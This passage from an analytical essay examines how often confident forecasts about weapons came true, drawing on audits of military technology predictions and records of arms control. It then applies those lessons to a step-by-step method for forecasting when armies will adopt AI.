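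The twelve claims are also not independent, because they cover only six weapons and one event can settle several of them. The Second World War alone decided the five claims about gas and bombing. If Churchill had persuaded his Chiefs of Staff to use gas in July 1944, the gas claim would have held and the share would have risen from 25% to 33%. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval.

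### Which kinds of claim held

| Kind of claim | Claims | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fielding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Use | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dominance | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The three claims that held all predicted that someone would build or use a weapon. They were half of the six claims about building, fielding or use, while none of the six dominance claims held completely. This contrast is only suggestive, because if the kind of claim made no difference, all three successes would still fall outside the dominance group about 9% of the time by chance. The underlying rate for dominance claims could also still be fairly high. If they held 46% of the time, all six would fall short about 2.5% of the time (0.54 to the sixth power).

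*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. A dominance claim is a prediction about effects, and it usually rests on a prediction about the technology as well. Wise also found that expertise helped little, and that experts in the specific field did no better than other people.

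### The warnings

Four warnings from the closed cases have a known outcome: Wilkinson's about gas (1927), Baldwin's about the end of European civilisation (1932), Kennedy's about nuclear powers (1963) and McNamara's about missile defence (1967). None of the feared events happened, and in every case but Baldwin's, somebody acted to prevent the event.

Adding the four warnings to the twelve claims would lower the share that held to 3 in 16, or 19%, partly because disasters that people may have averted would count as forecasting errors. Four warnings are too few to show that warnings are usually wrong. Even if 60% of such warnings came true, all four would fail about one time in forty.

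### The revolution in military affairs

Larger audits avoid some of these problems because they use whole lists of forecasts instead of famous quotations. Several of those lists come from a 1990s debate among American defence specialists about a "revolution in military affairs". The phrase meant a change in how armed forces organise, equip themselves and fight, as large as those that tank warfare, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons brought in the 1930s and 1940s.

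Advocates of the revolution often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every two years. They tended to argue that other fields, such as rocketry and ground vehicles, were starting to improve at a similar pace. Some expected light vehicles moving at up to 200 kilometres an hour to replace heavy tanks, or new sensors to make the oceans transparent. Advocates wanted to cut American forces and overseas deployments to pay for research and new weapons.

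Michael O'Hanlon, the Brookings analyst who later admitted he had underrated robotics, doubted most of this. In a 2000 book, he drew on basic physics, the scientific literature and conversations with experts at the weapons laboratories to forecast how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. He saw nothing in engines or armour that would let a light vehicle survive at such speeds, and pointed out that almost no electromagnetic radiation travels more than 100 to 200 metres through water.

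In 2018 he graded his own forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He had used three ratings. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to about 20%, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before.

| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised up | Revised down |
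|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 29 | 19 | 3 | 7 |

He left 19 of the 29 ratings (66%) unchanged and suggested an A-minus for himself. He had called two technologies revolutionary, computer hardware and software, and he thought both forecasts had been right. Most of the 17 unchanged "moderate" ratings covered established equipment such as ships, armour, jet engines and explosives.

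He did much worse in the middle row, where he had to revise all eight forecasts of high change. He lowered seven to moderate: chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons. He raised the eighth, robotics, to revolutionary. His only other upward revisions were for radar and missiles, which he moved from moderate to high.

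Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched the 2018 ratings 24 times, or 83%, compared with 66% for O'Hanlon's forecasts. But it would have missed computers and robotics, which mattered most. Hit rates favor cautious forecasts because most technologies change slowly in any twenty years, and they give a forecast about diesel engines the same weight as one about computers.

The A-minus is also less reliable because O'Hanlon was grading himself, and did so four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he could still describe drones as important only in niche areas. He acknowledged a gap that his table could not show. Because he looked at technologies one at a time, he did not anticipate how miniaturised computers would combine with other equipment to make drones useful. He also underestimated how exposed those computers would leave armed forces to hackers.

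### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran the most careful test of military forecasts from the same decade. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) collected forecasts from five sources: a magazine article, a think tank report, an Army project, O'Hanlon's book and a military adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They merged duplicates, which left 81 statements.

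Kott and Perconti asked ten senior Army scientists, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, to score the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each scientist worked alone and could skip subjects outside their field, so each statement received between four and ten scores. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, giving more weight to those who knew the subject best.

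The average was 0.76. The results differed sharply by subject:

| Subject of the forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 0.50 |

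The first three subjects, which concern information, averaged 0.87 over 38 forecasts. The other four, which concern physical effects, averaged 0.65 over 43. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries. If only scores above 0.5 count, chance would produce the resulting gap about once in 30 tries.

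These figures are much higher than the 25 to 33% in the count of inevitability claims, mostly because the standard was easier to meet. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in operational use, even as an experiment. Most of the scientists, for example, gave the highest score to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, yet the American military fell far short of Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned ground combat vehicles. The study therefore tests claims that a weapon will be built and provides little evidence about claims of fielding, use or dominance.

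Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' hedges. If someone had written that a technology might become available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they rewrote it to say that the technology would be available. Cautious forecasters therefore lost marks for things they had called only possible. This also means that 0.76 is not a success rate for confident forecasts, because it doesn't reflect how sure the forecasters were.

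The scores do not count technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster who lists ten safe items and misses the most important invention of the period can still score 100%. Kott and Perconti called this a profound limitation and warned that a country that misses a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise.

Some statements in their sample predicted that something would not arrive, such as O'Hanlon's forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and purely naval or air systems, so the sample barely overlaps with the weapons in the count of claims. It overlaps heavily with O'Hanlon's own audit, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. His book supplied 33 of the statements, more than any other source.

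### Older audits and recent ones

The best-known audit of confident forecasts is Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), which reviewed Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" by 2000. Eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. As in the later Army study, forecasts about computers and communications did best, with about 80% judged good and timely, compared with less than 50% in most other fields. Inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence was among the four worst-rated forecasts.

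This audit is useful because Kahn and Wiener said how sure they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They gave the innovations on a second, "less likely" list odds of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they must have given each item on the main list more than an 83% chance. About 45% of those items came true, far fewer than their confidence implied. Confidence is not always so misplaced. American intelligence agencies' firm judgements about nuclear programmes improved after 1960.

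STAR 21, an Army forecast published by the National Research Council in 1992, did worse on a stricter test. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, report that about a quarter of its predictions were right on target after 15 years. Some of the rest were too optimistic, such as those for electromagnetic guns and automated target recognition, and some were too cautious, such as those for computer memory. STAR 21 also missed the impact of the internet and the spread of wireless devices.

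*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did best at predicting when something would happen, while expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Success fell from 38 or 39% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti's summary of the results. In a follow-up for the Pentagon, team member Carie Mullins warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

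Researchers have done little new scoring of weapons forecasts since 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told a NATO audience that accuracy was "76% or better", which restates their earlier result. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, calls the evidence base for forecasting land warfare inadequate.

In the newest evidence on long-range forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, periods that had all ended by 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. The samples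 were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The study shows how good their judgement was, but it gives no share of claims that held because they gave probabilities instead of flat statements.

In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) has since made a forecast that can be checked in 2040. He expects that military technology may change faster over twenty years than it did over the previous twenty, mainly because of computers, robotics and AI.

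### Why the rates run from 14% to 76%

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system anywhere by the deadline | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 29 military technologies, 2000–2020 | His own rating still stood | 66% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | The panel judged that it had arrived | About 45% |
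| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years | Technology events with a stated year | Arrived close to that year | 38–39% |
| Lyons and colleagues | The Army's STAR 21 predictions | Right on target after 15 years | About 25% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | Technology events with a stated year | Arrived close to that year | 14% |

The rule about dates explains much of the gap between the highest and lowest success rates. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had a period of 20 years, so the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026. If the technology arrived in 2010, the forecast failed, although Kott and Perconti would have counted it as true. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time as often as they underestimated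 it, so a simple deadline would have turned a good many of the failures into successes.

The meaning of "arrived" matters just as much. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) judged MIT Technology Review's picks of "breakthrough technologies" by whether they had large markets. Only four had sales above $10 billion, and Funk also counted successful technologies that the magazine had missed. Many of the picks might have passed a test that required only a working product. Funk's test is closer to a claim that a weapon will be fielded, because it measures whether people bought the technology in quantity.

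The samples also differ in difficulty. Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to check, and nearly half of their statements concerned information technology, which forecasters have found easier in every audit that compared fields. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14% doesn't cover the horizon that Kott and Perconti tested. A forecaster can also choose easy questions. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, credits the economist Bryan Caplan with a perfect record, which he achieved mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

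So none of these rates applies directly to inevitability claims. The 76% rate is the closest match for claims that a weapon will be built by a generous deadline, and the 14% rate is the closest for claims that name the year. Kahn and Wiener's list is the best large sample of claims made with confidence, and its 45% rate falls within the wide interval around the rate for the twelve weapons claims. No audit has scored a large set of claims that a weapon would decide wars.

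## What separated the claims that held from those that failed

The individual cases, though few, are a better guide than a success rate to why some confident forecasts came true and others did not. The table gives answers to the same six questions for eight forecasts that someone would build, base or use a weapon. The forecasts about armed drones and about neutron warheads in Europe are not among the twelve claims counted, but their outcomes are just as useful for studying causes.

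| Forecast | Useful but not decisive? | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Did a countermeasure arrive? | Was there a cheaper or existing substitute? | Did a few governments control the decision? | Could a rule be obeyed and checked? | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines will sink merchant ships without warning | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Armies will use gas in the next great war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
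| Air forces will bomb cities | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Soviet Union will build a hydrogen bomb | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody tried | Yes |
| Ten or more states will soon have nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes, for American allies | No | Yes | No |
| The first American missile defence will grow | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO will base neutron warheads in Europe | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No rule | No |
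| Armed drones will become ordinary weapons | Yes | Not at first | Yes | No | No | No rule | Late |

The question about substitutes fits the results best, matching seven of the eight cases. Governments went ahead with a weapon when they had no other good way to do the same job, and mostly did without it when they had one. High explosive did more damage to cities than gas would have, and American protection gave West Germany and Japan much of what their own nuclear weapons would have. But Germany in 1917 had only submarines to seriously threaten British trade, and after the fall of France, Britain had little except bombers that could reach Germany. The exception is the hydrogen bomb, because large fission bombs could already destroy a city, but American leaders would not risk being without the new weapon if Stalin had it.

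The question about rules fits all five cases in which governments tried to make one. They kept the "no gas" rule, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limit on missile defences well enough to prove the forecasters wrong, but broke the rules on submarines and bombing. Rules may not be a separate cause, though, because governments more readily accept and keep a rule about a weapon they can do without.

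Fear of retaliation is consistent with six of the eight outcomes. The exceptions are the hydrogen bomb and city bombing, where both sides could retaliate and both went ahead. Scharre and Lamberth argue that Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, until German crews hit central London by mistake and the RAF responded. If so, fear of retaliation delayed the bombing by months but did not prevent it.

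Countermeasures do not distinguish the claims that held from those that failed. Armed forces kept using submarines, bombers and drones after convoys, radar and jamming appeared. Countermeasures did more to defeat claims that a weapon would dominate, because a weapon can stay in use for decades after it stops being unbeatable. But Sandys and Mabus were wrong for a different reason: piloted fighters could do jobs that missiles and drones could not.

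Control by a few governments does not separate the cases either, since it was present in three of the four forecasts that came true and three of the four that did not. The number of governments that had to agree for a forecast to come true may matter more. Germany could start unrestricted submarine warfare alone, whereas Kennedy's 1960 forecast needed six new nuclear states in four years, and basing neutron warheads in Europe needed both Washington and a willing host. But the forecasts about gas and missile defence failed even though each needed only one willing government.

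With only eight cases and six questions, some patterns could easily be due to chance. If someone filled in the six columns by tossing coins, at least one column would match seven or more of the eight results about one time in five. The people who answered the questions also already knew how each case turned out, and some of their answers could be reversed. Naval mines, for example, were arguably a cheaper substitute for submarines.

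### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth provide a larger sample. They list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets). They describe each outcome in a phrase such as "generally successful, with some exceptions", so grouping the outcomes takes some judgement. The second column of figures below updates their verdicts for events since they published in October 2022.

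| Outcome | 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | 15 |
| Largely successful | 10 | 8 |
| Mixed | 3 | 5 |
| Short-lived | 3 | 3 |
| Collapsed after working for a time | 3 | 4 |
| Failed | 6 | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 |

As of 2022, 26 of the 41 arms control attempts with known outcomes (63%) had at least largely succeeded. That is a higher rate than most people who talk about inevitable weapons would expect. It doesn't measure the chance that governments will restrain a new weapon, because the list includes only weapons that somebody tried to control, and Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule.

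Some of the successes were also easy. Five kept weapons out of Antarctica, the moon, the seabed, space (for weapons of mass destruction) and nuclear-free zones, and few governments had much wish to put weapons in most of those places. Without these five, the share of successes falls to 21 of 36, or 58%. All three cases of restraint without any agreement also count as successes, probably because a failed attempt at unspoken restraint leaves no document for a historian to find.

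Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by two factors. The first is desirability, meaning how much states want to control a weapon. States weigh its military value against how horrible it seems, because of the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. Military value counts most, which is why governments have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are more horrible. When a weapon has little military value, a modest amount of horror is enough to make states give it up. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy soldiers were torturing and killing prisoners caught with one.

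Their other factor is feasibility, or whether control can work once states want it. Control is more feasible when the rule is clear, soldiers can obey it, each side can see whether the other is obeying, and only a few states need to agree. Earlier rules also help. Modern bans on chemical weapons, for example, probably owe something to much older taboos against poison.

The list supports their point about clarity. By their own labels, 9 of the 13 bans on using a weapon succeeded at least largely, but none of the three agreements that only regulated its use did. Two of the failed bans were in effect partial rules, because one covered only undefended cities and the other covered only gas delivered by projectiles. Counting those two as partial rules gives 9 successes out of 11 for full bans and none out of 5 for partial rules. Drafters seem to have learned this, since the treaties on landmines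 and cluster munitions both open with a flat promise never to use the weapon and put the exceptions in the definitions. Australia made sure the cluster munitions treaty still allowed its artillery shells that release two anti-tank submunitions.

Complicated technical limits worked in the American and Soviet missile treaties, but only two governments had to agree on them, and neither had to follow them in the middle of a war.

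Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of legal scholars who offer longer lists. Sean Watts names six properties that affect whether a weapon resists regulation: how effective it is, how new, how widely deployed, how disruptive to the existing order, how notorious, and whether military doctors can already treat the wounds it causes. Rebecca Crootof, who studies only bans, names eight factors. Four are whether the weapon causes needless suffering, is indiscriminate, has proved useful, and is the only way to achieve some goal. The others are whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether an earlier rule exists, what the public thinks, and how many states support the ban and which ones.

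Crootof's question about whether a weapon is the only means to an end is close to the question about substitutes, which fitted the eight forecasts best. For example, armies lose little from the ban on blinding lasers because they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily. But the agreement between the two questions is weaker support than it looks, because six of the eight forecasts concern weapons also on the list of 44.

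Like adaptationism, a theory based on military value can become circular if analysts call a weapon useless because armies did not use it. Scharre and Lamberth avoid this with gas. They note that the threat alone forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot, and they treat the ban as a real case of states giving up a useful weapon.

### What has weakened since 2022

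The landmine treaty is a better test of the theory because the weapon and the rule stayed the same while the threat changed. Most countries joined after the Cold War, when many probably felt they were giving up something they did not use, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made antipersonnel mines look useful again to countries bordering Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

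Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members said the text does not allow (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The United States never joined the treaty, but in December 2025 Pete Hegseth dropped the country's own limits on where its forces could use mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

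Still, about 97% of the 166 countries in the treaty before the exits have stayed. The pattern fits the theory well, since the countries that left were those for which the weapon's value had risen most. It also suggests that people's horror at a weapon does little to protect a ban once its members feel threatened.

Lithuania, which withdrew in March 2025, is the only country to have left the treaty on cluster munitions. The ICRC said no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Five countries still went on to leave the landmine treaty. Countries outside the cluster munitions treaty have kept using the weapon. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) counts 112 members and lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members,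 as recent users. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and 2024.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty has replaced it, so for the first time since 1972 there is no binding cap on the two countries' strategic arsenals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The reason seems to be that a new treaty is less feasible now that three states need to agree instead of two. President Trump wants it to include China. China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). When the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced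 no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The updated column moves the strategic arms treaties from "successful" to "collapsed", and the landmine and cluster munition treaties from "largely successful" to "mixed". That leaves 23 successes out of 41, or 56%. Keeping the landmine and cluster munition treaties at "largely successful" would raise this to 61%. Accepting all the updated grades and also counting the neutron bomb as mixed, because the United States did build it, would lower it to 54%. The ban on chemical weapons could move down too, because of the use of gas in Ukraine, but Scharre and Lamberth's grade had already allowed for violations by Syria.

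### Abandoned weapons and forgotten claims

Matthijs Maas thinks any list of unbuilt weapons misses much of the restraint that has occurred, because people tend to forget them. His Verfassungsblog article lists many candidates, but he warns that the list may still be too short because it includes only projects that left a public record. Edward Teller's ideas included a bomb equivalent to ten billion tons of TNT, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. An American project planned to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.

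His best evidence is probably the spread of nuclear weapons, because historians have looked hard for every programme and are unlikely to have missed many. He estimates that governments began or considered about 31 to 38 programmes. Ten states, including South Africa, have built the bomb, so only about 26 to 32% of these programmes produced a weapon. But "considered" is a loose term, and a stricter definition would leave fewer abandoned programmes and a higher success rate.

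One objection is that many of these projects were bad ideas. Teller's bomb would have been far too big for any target on Earth. Communications satellites did the copper needles' job better, and long-range missiles made nuclear-powered bombers unnecessary. Sandberg notes that military weather modification was limited and unreliable when governments banned it in 1977, and he thinks bans on human reproductive cloning work simply because few people want it. Maas accepts that some of his cases ended because people thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else, but he says others ended because of political infighting, diplomacy or concern about risk.

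How much the objection matters depends on the question. Anyone who said in 1955 that nuclear-powered bombers were bound to come was wrong, whether the air force abandoned them out of fear or to save money. Maas's cases therefore count in full when grading inevitability claims, provided that someone made the claim, but most of them count for much less when deciding whether governments can hold back a weapon that works.

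### Why motives are hard to establish

Even after careful case studies, it is often unclear why someone gave up a technology. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three studies by Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. None of the three is about weapons.

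The potential benefits in the three cases were very large, but it was unclear who would have collected them. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but a country that cooled the planet would share those benefits with every other country. A vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. The problem is smaller for weapons, since a state that builds one gets most of the advantage itself.

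A second difficulty, which applies fully to weapons, is that opposition can make a technology look unworkable, and its poor performance then seems to justify the opposition. Critics of geoengineering experiments objected that nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody could show that without experiments. Nuclear power plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and protest slowed construction and therefore the learning that had reduced costs. Officers' dislike of gas between the wars may have held it back in the same way, but a historian who read only the planners' 1944 paper would conclude that gas failed because it was a poor weapon.

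AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* counts a technology as a resisted temptation only if the harm that deterred people would fall mainly on someone other than the person deciding, as when a government worries about distant strangers. Much of the best-known restraint in war would fail that test. Churchill's Chiefs of Staff, for example, worried about German gas falling on London, a danger to their own country. The paper lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and landmines only as cases that AI Impacts has not yet investigated.

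### Failures that may only be delays

A defender of inevitability can accept nearly all of this and answer that the weapons are only delayed, and some evidence supports that view. The United States abandoned a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Maas counts such missiles among his examples of restraint, but in October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. He also lists Brilliant Pebbles, but the plans for Golden Dome include similar orbiting interceptors. Even Japan's restrictions on firearms, the longest success on Scharre and Lamberth's list, ended after about 250 years.

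One of the 26 successes on the 2022 list had ended four years later. By a rough calculation, if successes kept ending at that pace, about 61% would still be intact after fifty years, or 22% if the landmine and cluster munition treaties also count as ended. Those four years may have been unusually bad for arms control, since they included the largest war in Europe since 1945.

The argument that a weapon is inevitable is strongest for weapons that are cheap and easy to hide. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority decides. He finds that they tend to fail when small groups can develop it out of sight, and that no ban has been completely effective. A government that chooses not to build hydrogen bombs can be fairly sure of noticing if a rival builds them, but it could hardly be as sure with software.

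A thirty-year delay is longer than most weapons programmes and most political careers, and a forecaster who predicted the weapon within a decade was still wrong. A delay can also become permanent if another technology does the job first, as when aircraft displaced the battleship before submarines could.

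## What the record implies for forecasting AI deployment

The claim that AI deployment is inevitable is too vague to grade, and part of it has already come true. Companies sell AI to anyone with a phone, and armies use it to steer drones and propose targets. A useful forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, such as an AI system taking over a particular job. The weapons cases suggest a way to make one:

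1. Name the system, the job and the organisation, because "AI" covers too many things to be right or wrong about.
2. Write a separate test and deadline for building, fielding, use and dominance, and drop any step that has already happened.
3. Estimate the chance of the first remaining step, then the chance of each later step on the assumption that the one before it has happened. At each step, ask what else could do the job and who could refuse.
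4. Multiply the chances together.

### A worked example

Suppose someone says that AI will inevitably take over planning in military headquarters. An army division, with ten to twenty thousand soldiers, has a large staff that turns its commander's intentions into orders. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Test | Deadline | Chance if the step before has happened | Overall chance |
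|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | In an exercise with independent judges, an AI system writes a division's orders for a week as well as a human staff does | End of 2028 | 95% | 95% |
| Fielded | At least two major armies use such systems in most of their division headquarters | End of 2032 | 60% | 57% |
| Used | One of those armies fights a war in which officers issue most of the system's orders unchanged | End of 2035 | 70% | 40% |
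| Dominant | Armies without such systems regularly lose to similar armies that have them | End of 2040 | 20% | 8% |

The first figure is high because forecasters have done best with information technology. The 60% is a judgement. Armies want faster planning, but their human staffs already do this work, and officers may resist a system that replaces them. The 70% allows for the chance that none of the armies with the system fights a war by 2035, or that officers use it only for advice.

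The last figure comes from the historical count of six dominance claims, one of which was a partial success. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the partial success counts as half, the corrected rate is (0.5 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or about 19%.

The four probabilities multiply to 8%, less than a tenth of the chance that someone builds the system. On Sherman Kent's scale, only the claim that someone will build it is close enough to certainty to be called "inevitable". An enthusiast who gave the four steps 99%, 90%, 95% and 50% would end at 42%, and a sceptic who gave them 90%, 40%, 50% and 10% would end at about 2%. They differ by nine points on whether anyone will build the system and by about forty on whether it will dominate, so arguing about whether it is feasible would do little to settle their disagreement.

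Multiplying average probabilities can also make the answer too low. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and ignore the use step. If progress is fast, there is a 90% chance that armies field the system and then a 40% chance that it dominates. If progress is slow, the chances are 30% and 5%. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 22.5%, gives 13.5%. The correct answer is half of 0.9 × 0.4 plus half of 0.3 × 0.05, or about 19%. The product of the averages is too low because armies are more likely to have fielded the system if progress was fast, which also makes dominance more likely. A forecaster therefore has to assume that armies have already fielded the system when estimating whether it will dominate.

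Hydrogen bombs have shaped strategy for seventy years without anyone using one in war. They are an exception to another assumption in the chain, that a weapon has to be used before it can dominate.

### Why AI may break the pattern

The weapons in the count mostly had one kind of customer, and someone had the power to block them. An ally could refuse to host neutron warheads, and Congress could close a missile site. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) instead describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings the largest gains when people redesign other technologies around it. Its civilian uses far outnumber its military ones, so the civilian economy drives its development. Even if a government banned autonomous weapons, its army could still end up using AI through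 the software it buys for translation, repairs and intelligence.

The count contains no technology of this kind, so it may be a poor guide. Someone in 1890 who called electricity certain to transform warfare would have been right. After the Second World War, the scientist Henry Tizard named the aircraft, the submarine and the discovery of electromagnetic waves as the three great influences on naval warfare in the twentieth century. A count of claims about electricity, engines and computers might contain many more correct predictions than a count of claims about gas and missile defence.

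AI is also easy to copy. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of several of the best American models and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 4 November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it, and no government can recall the copies. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to check, because a model looks like any other file on a server.

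AI might shorten the kind of delays that slowed earlier technologies. An army that wanted electricity had to train electricians first, but an AI system that can do skilled work could do much of the job of installing AI.

### Slow adoption and sudden bans

Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to be broad but slow. Electricity was also slow to change manufacturing. Engineers built the first industrial dynamos, which generate electricity, in the 1870s, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but they gained a lot once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

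Military adoption was just as slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide radio network by 1914, 26 years later. Germany gave its air force a complete set of radio equipment in 1938, 50 years after Hertz's demonstration. The same delays, counted from 2012, early in the current wave of AI, would end between 2038 and 2062. Ding and Dafoe suggest the 2050s, if AI follows electricity's timeline. They think strategists often confuse rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armed forces.

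Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can't establish how long such delays usually last, and they cite some evidence that delays have shortened over time. AI can supply skilled labour, but even very capable AI would not remove some of the other causes they describe, such as leaders' unwillingness to give up control. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers at sea thought it threatened their authority.

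Adoption was also uneven. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans read the Russian army's radio messages and captured 100,000 men. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which depended less on a broad electrical industry. A claim that AI deployment is inevitable may likewise be true of one army and false of another, which is another reason for forecasters to name the organisation they mean.

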